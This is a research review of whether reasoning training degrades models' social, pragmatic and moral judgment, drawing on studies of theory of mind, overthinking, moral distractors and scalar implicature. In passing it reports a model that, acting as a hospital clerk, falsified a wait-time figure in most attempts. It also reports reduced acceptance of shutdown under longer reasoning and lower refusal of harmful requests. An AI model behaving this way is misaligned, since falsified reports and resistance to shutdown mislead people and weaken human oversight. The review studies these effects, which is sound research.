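During Olmo 3's zero-RL training, $H$ rose from 47.1% to 73.7% and $F$ from 19.9% to 25.4%, which raised $d'$ from 0.77 to 1.29. The word "wait" had become a better sign of a mistake, although the researchers had predicted that it would lose its connection with errors. It had also become more common where nothing was wrong. On one problem, the base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", whereas the final model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

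False alarms could do more harm in a reply to the friend, where rechecking seldom settles anything. But the test used only arithmetic mistakes, so it doesn't show how often false alarms occur on moral questions.

### A word is only a proxy for a habit

Whether a model writes "wait" is an unreliable sign of whether it is reconsidering a step. Annotators with PhD-level training looked at samples of the word from Olmo 3's early training and judged that it marked real reflection in 2 of 27 cases from pretraining and 15 of 27 from mid-training.

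Having a language model label the behaviour directly can be worse. In another sample, one such judge's labels showed the share of sentences revising an earlier step falling from 26.0% to 12.9% over zero-RL, while the human panel's labels showed it rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second judge model's figures were close to the panel's, so the choice of judge alone could have reversed the conclusion. The same could happen in any study that uses a model to count enumeration or commitment in reasoning traces.

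"Wait" is also a poor match for some of the habits in the hypothesis. It is closest to case enumeration, because both keep a question open. A model with escalating commitment should write it less as the trace goes on. (Researchers have also followed how models read "some" and "or" from one training stage to the next, which is nearer to everyday understanding.)

### Inherited and reinforced habits

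Reinforcement learning rarely creates a habit like this one, because GRPO can only reward text that the model writes during training. A word that never appears in the model's attempts gets no reward.

Training can reinforce a word that the base model writes only very rarely. The one zero-RL run in which "wait" appeared started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had written it once in 434,190 tokens. If attempts average 1,000 tokens, that is about one attempt in 434, which is often enough for training to reinforce the word over many thousands of attempts. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in this base model, because its pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic text.

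This argument applies less to case enumeration. Base models learn from proofs that go through every case, so RLVR would have plenty of examples to reinforce from the start, even in a base model that had never seen a reasoning trace. RLVR could therefore be the stage that makes enumeration common, even given the finding that "wait" has to be inherited.

An experiment on a much larger model appears to challenge the idea that reasoning habits are inherited. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model and reported that it spontaneously began to check its own work, explore several approaches in parallel and write more like a human. Scale may matter, since the largest zero-RL models that Kou and colleagues examined had 32 billion parameters.

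Tang and colleagues' description of their method sounds a lot like amplification of a habit the base model already had. They say that step-by-step reasoning has a very low probability in the base model and that the first stage of training has to raise it aggressively. To encourage long reasoning, they also chose a formula that gives longer correct answers more weight, but they later changed it because the traces grew too long. To show that a habit is new, researchers need to report how often the base model already displayed it, as Kou and colleagues recommend.

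Imitating reasoning traces can also have good effects. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer and whether that reasoning was enough to verify the answer. Rewarding correct answers did not guarantee either property. Fine-tuning the model first on a small set of high-quality traces substantially improved both measures, and they kept improving during RLVR. The effect of RLVR can therefore depend on what the model has imitated beforehand. The researchers got similar benefits without expert traces by adding rewards for the two properties.

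### Two ways of learning the same mathematics

Kou and colleagues' results also hint at which habits spread. They tested several models on university-level science and engineering questions, using a prompt that began with five worked examples. Olmo 3's zero-RL model wrote "wait" only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens on these questions, compared with 17.1 times on school word problems. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's traces wrote it 4.1 times per 1,000 tokens, about as often as it did on mathematics. One possible explanation is that the zero-RL model copied the style of the worked examples and the Qwen model didn't.

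Huan and colleagues trained three copies of a model on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the first copy's scores outside formal reasoning, while imitating thinking traces lowered the second's. The third copy imitated solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written without thinking traces. Both imitating copies were trained only on correct solutions.

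The researchers wanted to know how much of each model's gain in mathematics carried over to other work. For a group of tests $g$, they first averaged the relative improvement over the base model:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

$B_g$ is the set of tests in the group, and $R_b$ is the score on test $b$. The Transferability Index divides this by the improvement in mathematics:

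$$\text{TI}_g = \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

A positive index means that the model also improved at the other tasks, and a negative one means that it got worse at them. The index for what Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks was +29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after imitation of thinking traces. It was −250.2 after imitation of the solutions written without thinking. The underlying scores are easier to interpret:

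| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitating thinking traces | Imitating solutions without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Questions about a passage, in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

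The model trained by reinforcement learning did at least as well as the base model on all four non-reasoning tests. Most of its positive index comes from the conversational questions, where the base scored only 10.0, so even a small gain is large in relative terms. Without that test, the index would fall from 29.3 to about 4.6. The results are therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserved general ability than that it improved it.

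The figure of −250.2 is misleading in a different way. The model that imitated solutions without thinking traces lost less on these tests than the one that imitated thinking traces. Its index is far lower only because its performance in mathematics barely improved, which made the denominator tiny.

Some of the losses may also not reflect a loss of ability. Random guessing about whether content is made up should be right about half the time, so scores of 2.3 and 3.3 suggest that the models often failed to answer in a form the test could score. The test of common sense about time is more informative about the hypothesis, because the score collapsed only after imitation of thinking traces, as one would expect if long reasoning were the problem. Both kinds of imitation lowered scores on following instructions by about the same amount.

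Released models mostly fit the same pattern. All nine that had learned by imitation had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks. Of the six trained by reinforcement learning, only DAPO-Qwen-32B did, at −6.8. These models differ in many other ways, but the results agree with the controlled experiment, which makes reinforcement learning alone an unlikely cause of a general loss of ability.

Huan and colleagues also looked at how each kind of training changed a model's choice of words. They asked the models to write a resignation email to a boss, and checked which tokens the base model would have ranked differently. The model trained by reinforcement learning had 14 such tokens, several of which suited the task, such as "formally". A model trained by imitation had 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and many instances of "Wait". This is only one example, but it shows vocabulary from mathematical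 reasoning appearing in the response to an ordinary request.

None of the twelve tests in the study measured social or moral judgment. The closest was a set of exam questions for healthcare specialists, which included some psychology, but a model could answer those from memory and still give someone bad advice.

The comparison also doesn't fully rule out RLVR as a cause. Qwen3-32B, which supplied the solutions for imitation, had already been through reinforcement learning, so models trained on its solutions could have picked up habits that RLVR had strengthened. A cleaner experiment would train one model on traces a teacher produced before RLVR and another on traces the same teacher produced afterwards.

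### Reasoning models and the chat models behind them

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on reasoning traces with the chat models they came from, using tests of general knowledge, instruction following and safety. Most scores fell, some steeply. For example, s1.1-32B met all the requirements of a prompt 37% of the time, compared with 77% for its parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It refused 49% of plainly harmful requests, while its parent refused 95%.

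The damage varied between models. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on R1's output, scored slightly higher than the original Llama model on general knowledge and resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful replies. The quality and variety of the text a model imitates may matter as much as whether it is trained by imitation.

Zhao and colleagues then made the models answer without a reasoning trace. OpenThinker-32B had refused 46% of the harmful requests when it reasoned first, but without the trace it refused 89%, close to its parent model's 95%. Fine-tuning had therefore left intact most of the ability to refuse that it seemed to have destroyed, and reasoning first was suppressing it. The refusal rate of s1.1-32B rose only to 65%, so some of its loss persisted even without a trace. Most of the models also did much worse on general knowledge when they skipped the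 trace.

In a further experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise each reasoning trace and gave the model the summary in place of the original. With the summaries, s1.1-32B satisfied all of a prompt's requirements 54% of the time instead of 37%, and its score on general knowledge rose from 44% to 70%. The clearest difference was that the summaries contained far less self-reflection, which fits the idea that repeated rechecking does harm. However, GPT-4o may also have tidied up the reasoning in other ways, and summaries made some of the other models worse at following instructions.

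Zhao and colleagues conclude that gaining reasoning ability through either imitation or reinforcement learning can degrade these skills, but their before-and-after comparisons all involve imitation. They acknowledge that they had no intermediate checkpoints for the models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. They also included no moral dilemmas. Their closest test was refusing harmful requests, but recognising a dangerous request is a much narrower skill than advising the friend.

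### Moral choices at each stage

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested, at successive stages of training, whether a model does what it judges to be right. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. In one conversation, the model is asked which figure Dana should enter. In another, it is told that it is Dana and has to choose. Olmo 3's Instruct model judged that the honest figure was right, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

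Each scenario also has a twin without the incentive. This matters because a model might choose differently when acting than when judging even if it has nothing to gain. Let $p_D$ be the probability the model gives to the wrong option when it acts, and $p_J$ the probability it gives to that option when it judges. The effect of the pressure is

$$E = (p_D - p_J) - (p_D^{\text{twin}} - p_J^{\text{twin}})$$

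On 586 scenarios, the incentive already widened the gap between acting and judging by 1.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning ($E = 0.015$). Preference tuning did not increase $E$. RLVR added 0.004, but this increase disappeared after adjusting for RLVR's general tendency to make the model's choices more decisive.

The clearest shift was in the twins, where the model had nothing to gain. The gap between acting and judging was 0.021 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.033 after preference tuning and 0.039 after RLVR. The increase at preference tuning remained after adjusting for decisiveness, but it was unclear whether the increase at RLVR did. In Tülu 3, the gap also grew at preference tuning, by 0.017, then fell slightly during RLVR.

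These effects are small; by comparison, a direct instruction to take the wrong option moved the final Olmo 3 model by about 50 percentage points. But unlike the other stage comparisons, these results are about moral choices, and they suggest that RLVR plays at most a minor role.

The rest of the training recipe seems to matter more. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu 3 started from the same base model, yet $E$ was 0.028 for Meta's model and 0.001 for Tülu 3. Tülu 3 already showed no detectable effect after its first stage of post-training, so the two models probably diverged early.

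In the comparison of stages, the models had to answer with a single letter, without a reasoning trace. The results can therefore show a lasting change in what a model chooses, but not a habit that worsens its choices only when it reasons first. Running the same scenarios on Olmo 3's zero-RL checkpoints, with and without a reasoning trace, would come much closer to isolating how rewarding correct mathematics affects moral choices.

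## Enumerating cases in social reasoning

Case enumeration suits the seating problem because the number of cases is finite. Once one of the two people who refuse to sit next to each other has a seat, the other has only five to choose from. A solver who forgets the seat directly opposite gets the wrong total, so the reward favours complete lists.

The list of possible explanations for what someone is thinking is open-ended. A colleague who answers a long email with "Fine" might be annoyed, busy, typing on her phone or brief with everyone. It is easy to think of a fifth explanation, and her reply doesn't rule out any of them.

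A long list also creates more chances to accept something false. Suppose a model starts with the right reading of a situation and then considers $n$ alternatives. If it wrongly accepts each one with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that it abandons the right reading is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

When checks are as reliable as they are in simple arithmetic, with $\varepsilon$ at perhaps 0.1%, ten alternatives carry a risk of about 1%. When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the risk is about 40%. (If the first reading was wrong, the same list gives the model ten chances to find a better one, so the net effect depends on how good its first impressions are.)

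Psychologists test theory of mind with false-belief stories, in which a character misses an important change. For example, Maya puts her lunch in the office fridge and goes to a meeting. While she is away, Tom moves it to a cupboard. Where will Maya look when she comes back? A model that enumerates could talk itself out of the right answer like this:

1. Maya did not see Tom move the lunch, so she will look in the fridge.
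2. But the meeting room might be next to the kitchen, and she might have seen him through the door.
3. Tom might also have sent her a message, as a considerate colleague would.
4. The fridge seems too easy an answer, so the question may be a trick.
5. Maya probably knows about the move and will look in the cupboard.

The story neither supports nor contradicts steps 2 to 4. The right answer depends on a convention that such stories rarely state: characters know only what the story shows them learning. Questioning an unstated assumption is often useful in mathematics, but here it leads the model to the wrong answer.

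### Reasoning models on theory-of-mind tests

Gong and colleagues gave nine models three sets of multiple-choice questions. HiToM tests how deeply a model can nest beliefs. "Where is the lunch?" would be a question of order zero, "Where does Maya think the lunch is?" would be order one, and "Where does Tom think Maya thinks the lunch is?" would be order two. HiToM goes up to order four, and some of its characters deceive others. ToMATO uses conversations between two characters and stops at order two. ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states, such as desires and emotions, but needs only order one.

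The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for the ordinary model or mode and then for the reasoning one.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
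| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Reasoning models scored lower than the non-reasoning models they were paired with in every comparison on ToMATO, higher in every comparison on ToMBench, and higher in two of five on HiToM. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as the half point between GPT-4o and o3 on ToMATO. A general failure of reasoning models at social questions would not produce this pattern.

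The losses are mostly on questions about more deeply nested beliefs. On HiToM's simplest questions, R1 and V3 were about equal, at 98.8% and 97.9%, but on fourth-order questions R1 scored 19.6% and V3 60.8%. On ToMATO, turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode left its accuracy on first-order beliefs at about 72% but lowered its accuracy on second-order beliefs from 59.5% to 49.3%.

Average scores also don't show how many answers changed. On HiToM's 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes. Turning thinking on corrected 49 other answers but made 39 wrong that were right with it off.

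Gong and colleagues also read the traces behind wrong answers and found five recurring mistakes. Two resemble steps 2 to 4 of the lunch example: choosing an answer that the story does not support, and assuming that events followed the usual pattern for such situations. The other three were losing track of who had seen what, confusing one character's view with another's, and treating a character's claim as a fact. These could easily reflect limited capability. Without a count of each kind of mistake, the traces cannot show how much of the loss comes from enumeration.

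### Answer options and two interventions

A multiple-choice question gives the model a list of cases. Gong and colleagues print a HiToM example that lists 15 containers, most of which never appear in the story. They noticed that reasoning models often stopped following the story and looked for a reason to pick one of the containers, a shortcut they call option matching.

To test this, the researchers removed the options and asked the models to name the container themselves. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. With thinking off, the same Qwen3-8B weights fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. This is probably the study's most direct evidence that enumeration is involved, because the researchers removed the list without changing the story. The result may apply less to advice, because a person asking about a padded expense claim seldom supplies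 15 options.

They then tried two interventions. One, Slow-to-Fast, counts how often the model writes "wait" and, when the model is about to write it a third time, inserts a sentence telling it to answer from intuition. On HiToM this raised accuracy from 57.1% to 70.1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's traces and from 48.1% to 55.7% for Qwen3-8B, but it hardly affected Qwen3-32B. On ToMBench it made almost no difference to four of the five models and lowered the fifth's accuracy by about three points.

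Think-to-Match hides the answer options until the model has finished reasoning. It helped on HiToM but not on the other two tests. The questions in those two tests are more open, so a model that reasons without seeing the options can reach a sensible answer that is not among them.

In one ToMBench story, a manager who supports an employee reads the employee's review form, looks up as the employee walks past and nods. When asked why the manager nodded, the model considered at least half a dozen explanations, many introduced by "maybe" or "alternatively", and decided that the nod showed support. Once it saw the options, it chose the one in the answer key, that the manager wants to tell the employee his evaluation is good. So a model can list many explanations and still choose the keyed answer. The question is open enough that even the key is debatable, because another option was that the manager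 was simply greeting the employee.

### Did the models run out of room?

Gong and colleagues report that more reasoning lowered accuracy on HiToM. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. The researchers made the Qwen models answer after a fixed number of reasoning tokens, and a cap of 1,500 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 48.1% to 70.6%. On ToMATO and ToMBench, changing the effort setting made little difference.

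Another possible explanation is the output limit, which Gong and colleagues set at 2,048 tokens for every model that allows the setting. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 8,000 characters, and R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000. In many of those cases, R1 may have hit the limit before giving an answer. Gong and colleagues do not say how they scored such cases, but a scoring program that finds no answer would normally mark the attempt wrong.

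This would explain several of the results even if judgment had not declined. Questions with more nesting need longer traces, so more of them would hit the limit. A cap on thinking and Slow-to-Fast would both help by forcing an answer before the limit is reached. On HiToM, the best cap for Qwen3-32B was 2,000 tokens, just below the overall limit. If o3's hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, high effort would have reached it more often. Removing the options may have helped partly by shortening the traces.

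Enumerating cases could make a model reach its token limit before it answers, or lead it to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Only the second would be a failure of judgment. The researchers could distinguish the two by reporting how many attempts ended without an answer, or by repeating the test with a much higher limit.

The benefit of moderate reasoning looks better supported. Qwen3-8B scored about 15 points higher with capped thinking than in non-thinking mode. Asking DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3%. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that a version of Claude did better on altered stories with thinking than without. So if enumerating cases is harmful, the harm must come from doing it too much.

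### Longer reasoning on simpler tasks

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models from 2025 for inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. Accuracy did not fall this way on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers built tasks that might produce a decline.

The simplest tasks add irrelevant details to trivial counting questions. In an example from Gema and colleagues, the model must say how many fruits a person has when they have an apple and an orange, but the prompt adds a friend's riddle that gives a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces grew longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80%. In its traces,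 the model often reached the simple answer, then returned to the distracting details and tried to use everything in the prompt.

OpenAI's models mostly ignored such details but had trouble with questions framed like familiar puzzles. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in a famous probability puzzle, and then asks how many rooms there are (one). The models, especially o3, tended to be more accurate when the researchers added more irrelevant sentences, apparently because the extra text hid the resemblance to the puzzle.

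The third task is the most similar to weighing considerations in a moral question. Models predicted students' grades from details of their lives, such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Showing the model a few students with their actual grades largely solved this problem. A model that considers every item on a list could make the same mistake with the padded expenses, by treating a minor worry as if it mattered as much as the colleague's job.

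The fourth kind of failure, a loss of focus, occurred on logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, jobs and so on. The shortest traces worked through the clues in order, while the longest often went through every possible configuration and included doubts about sound deductions.

The fifth concerned the models' stated attitudes. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning. For o3 it rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

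The logic puzzles fit the hypothesis poorly. They have a finite set of cases and a single correct answer, so exhaustive listing should suit them, yet it seemed to get in the way there too. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) describes overthinking in general as a loop in which the model keeps proposing a hypothesis, developing it, checking it and starting again. Social questions may be just one more place where this loop runs too long, although the lack of a clear stopping signal could make it worse. The paper also cites work on questions that lack necessary information, where models often noticed the gap early and then speculated at length about what the user had meant, much like the search for a trick in step 4 of the lunch example.

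### Does confusion cause both the length and the error?

Hu and colleagues report from several studies that wrong answers tend to have longer traces. Enumerating cases might cause the errors, but the finding fits equally well with a common cause for both the length and the errors. A model that misreads a puzzle at the start might write more because it keeps running into contradictions, and then answer wrongly because of the misreading. Stopping it earlier would save tokens but would not correct the answer.

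Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how many tokens to use and compared average accuracy across the budgets. Because the researchers set the budget, the long group cannot end up with a larger share of the questions that confuse the model. In the natural version, the model chose its own length, and the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. This controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but an attempt that goes wrong early can still be among the longest.

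The Claude models' accuracy on counting with mathematical distractors fell with longer reasoning both when they chose their own reasoning length and when they were assigned a budget, so confusion alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Confusion could more easily explain other results. R1's accuracy on counting with five distractors fell from 70% to 30%, the largest drop on these tasks, but only when it chose its own length. On the logic puzzles, all nine models became less accurate with longer reasoning when they chose the length. With assigned budgets, accuracy rose with length for four of them and showed no clear trend for the rest. The models may therefore have tried every configuration of the puzzles because they were already confused.

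The controlled version also has a weakness, because its prompt told the models in capital letters that they must use all their thinking tokens, which could encourage padding. But in a milder version, which said that the models need not use the whole budget, the Claude models still became less accurate on the counting task as their reasoning grew longer.

Researchers set effort levels and token caps themselves, as they do assigned budgets, so confusion on particular questions cannot by itself explain why o3 did worse at high effort or why Qwen3-8B did better under a cap. The doubt about unfinished answers is more serious for those results. The best evidence that extra reasoning itself does harm therefore comes from counting and grade prediction, which don't require inferring what other people think.

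### Irrelevant details in moral questions

The theory-of-mind tests measure social reasoning but not moral judgment. A model can correctly predict where Maya will look and still give poor advice about whether Tom should apologise. The nearest moral equivalents are studies of whether models identify the relevant considerations and ignore the rest.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short pleasant or unpleasant stories before moral questions. An unpleasant story might describe a smelly stranger at a railway station, and a pleasant one a quiet breakfast. The model then chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring a hit-and-run victim.

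In clear-cut cases like this, an unpleasant story lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the right action from 96% to 67%. A neutral story lowered it to 76%, so most of the drop came from adding any story at all. For Qwen3-4B, a neutral story did not lower the probability, but an unpleasant one lowered it from 98% to 86%. For GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, it fell by only about one point.

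These models answered with a single letter and no reasoning trace, so long reasoning cannot have caused the problem. Shaw and colleagues then turned reasoning on for the clear-cut cases, which reduced the distractors' effect but did not eliminate it. This counts against the hypothesis, which predicts that more reasoning would increase the effect of an irrelevant story.

In its reasoning traces, Qwen3-4B tried to connect the story with the decision. After reading about an untidy roommate, it suggested that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and discussed how that might affect the choice. The model showed this habit on a moral question, yet reasoning still made the answers more stable overall. This is some evidence for the third link in the four-link chain and against the fourth, at least for easy choices between two actions. Distractors might do more harm in an open-ended reply, where nothing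 forces the model to discard a consideration once it has raised it.

Earlier work found a larger problem with noticing what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked 590 people to compare moral analyses by six models with analyses by members of the public. On tidy published dilemmas, four of the models were better than the human writers at identifying the morally relevant features, and none was significantly worse. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. Reasoning did not appear to be a handicap on the tidy dilemmas, where the reasoning model o1 came second only to GPT-4o at identifying relevant features.

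Some of the same researchers later reached a more favourable conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models, all running at high reasoning effort, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added distracting stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories and asked again. The number of features listed changed significantly in most conditions, but the content stayed similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between lists for the same case was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

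This is good evidence that noise does not make current models miss the main considerations, but much weaker evidence that they leave out trivial ones. The measure finds the closest match for each feature and averages the results. If ten features match at 0.85 and the model adds an irrelevant one that matches at 0.55, the average falls only to about 0.82, which is well within the range the models scored. The study also weights every feature equally and has no low-effort condition. Running the same cases at low and high effort, and asking the models to rank the features, would test much more directly whether long reasoning gives minor considerations too much weight.

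### Listing considerations and choosing among them

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, directly measured how many considerations models can list. They used the dilemmas in MOREBENCH, for which philosophers had written grading criteria, and asked models to write their own criteria. Three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. When the same models discussed the dilemmas instead, their answers satisfied only 68% to 72% of the philosophers' criteria.

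Four small models, including Mistral 7B v0.1, captured 81% to 86%. Mistral 7B v0.1 dates from 2023, before RLVR became common, so models did not need reasoning training to produce a long list of moral considerations. That training could still make them more likely to produce one unprompted.

Zhu and Lazar argue that an open-ended answer that omits some considerations is not necessarily bad, because moral reasoning "is not a matter of enumerating as many considerations as possible". A good answer has to organise the relevant considerations into a coherent case. But many tests give credit for each consideration a reply mentions, so they could score enumeration as good judgment.

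The models' lists also included more than twice as many criteria missing from the philosophers' lists as the reverse, in a comparison of 11 models on 100 dilemmas. The largest group of these extra criteria concerned general good practice, such as balanced framing or separating facts from assumptions, which is partly to be expected from a request for grading criteria. The philosophers' lists more often had unmatched points about specific consequences, including effects on someone's career or reputation. A reply built from the models' extra points could remind the friend to be fair to everyone involved without mentioning that the colleague might lose her job over twenty pounds a month.

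## Reading everyday words as logic

Before a model can weigh any considerations, it has to work out what the person meant. If a teacher says that some students passed, listeners usually infer that not all of them did. They infer this because a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would normally have said "all". But in logic, "some" means at least one and possibly all, so the sentence would still be true if the whole class had passed. Linguists call the listeners' inference a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale of strength, and choosing the weaker word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply. Similarly, an offer of soup or salad suggests that the guest can't have both, although "or" in logic allows both.

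A speaker who says "some" can withdraw the inference to "not all" without contradiction, for example by adding "in fact, all of them did". The strength of such inferences varies between words. Cho (2026) notes in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that "some" reliably suggests "not all", while "warm" suggests "not hot" much more weakly.

Good advice depends on inferences like these. Suppose the friend with the padded expenses adds that some people on the team know about it. She probably means that others don't, so a good reply would avoid spreading the news. A model that leaves open whether everyone knows might suggest raising it at a team meeting. People also tend to be less direct when the subject is delicate. *CEI* (2026) cites a standard theory of politeness in which speakers become more indirect as the threat to someone's standing and the difference in power increase.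 *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) points out that a model that takes an indirect refusal literally may do what the person refused.

Mathematics uses the literal meanings. If some of the numbers in a problem are even, they may all be even, and a model that assumes otherwise can get the wrong answer and lose the reward. RLVR on mathematics might therefore teach a model to read "some" as "at least one" everywhere. This habit would be closely related to case enumeration, because the model keeps every logically possible case open, including those the speaker meant to rule out.

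### The same model with more thinking

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how thinking affects these readings in 40 open and seven closed reasoning models. They kept each model's weights fixed and varied only how much it thought. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play. "Yes" is the everyday reading and "no" is the literal one. The effect of thinking is the change in the share of everyday readings:

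$$\Delta R = R_{\text{natural}} - R_{\text{off}}$$

$R_{\text{natural}}$ is the share when the model's thinking ends on its own, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens, and $R_{\text{off}}$ is the share with thinking turned off. Some models don't allow thinking to be turned off, so the researchers gave them an empty reasoning trace or compared their lowest and highest effort settings.

Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or", or both significantly more literally. Four became less literal, five showed no significant change, and one shifted in only one answer format. The table shows changes in percentage points for a selection of models. The last column gives the change in accuracy on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions.

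| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | +26.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |

These figures come from small sets of items, but the main result also appeared in larger sets. With 300 items for each word, the shifts for Qwen3-32B were −55.6 and −52.7 points.

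A model could also seem more literal just because thinking makes it say "no" more often. To check this, Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the everyday answer. On "some", thinking still made gpt-oss-20b about 12 points more literal and Qwen3.5-9B about 32 points more literal. But Qwen3-8B moved towards the everyday reading, by 22.7 points from a starting level near zero, so part of its original shift may have come from saying "no" more often.

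In another check, models judged whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false, given the first. Thinking made 21 of 24 models more literal on at least one of the two words. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that this wording tests what follows from a sentence instead of what the speaker believes. "May be true" is then the logically correct answer, so the result is weaker evidence about everyday understanding.

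The direction of the effect in Claude models depended on the format. Across the logical words, thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's everyday readings by 19 points in the yes-or-no format and lowered them by 10 in the three-way choice. Much of the rise was a shift towards answering "yes", since thinking made the everyday reading less common when the question was reworded. Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the everyday reading under both yes-or-no wordings. The DeepSeek-V4 models were tested only in the original yes-or-no format, so a shift towards "yes" could explain some of their rise too. Cho found that format also mattered for small, older models, which favoured the everyday reading much more often when they compared two interpretations than when they judged one at a time.

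### The everyday reading comes first

Kou and colleagues also cut off each model's reasoning trace at successive points and made it answer from what it had written so far. With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B gave "some" its everyday reading 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In 67.4% of the traces, the model gave the everyday reading at one or more early cuts and the literal one at the end.

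This pattern resembles the theory-of-mind failures in which further reasoning replaces a model's correct first answer with a wrong one. It also shows that short and long traces can have opposite effects on the same model. However, Qwen3-32B had no early rise, and its everyday readings became rarer as the trace went on.

The change doesn't seem to depend on the vocabulary of logic. Words such as "technically" came before the switch in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces that changed from one reading to the other, and such words were just as common in traces that didn't change. (The method also has a limit: an answer forced from half a trace shows what the model would say at that point, which may differ from any interpretation it holds internally.)

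### Where thinking improves understanding

Thinking often helped with meanings that depend on context. In Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on figurative language by 10.7 points and on one set of indirect answers by 17.5. In one example from that set, someone who is asked whether they want a new challenge replies that they have been bored at work. Accuracy on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted, rose by 22.2 points. For instance, "She has stopped padding her claims" takes for granted that she used to pad them. Kou and colleagues tested 14 models on another set of indirect answers and another set of presuppositions, and thinking made no model significantly worse on either.

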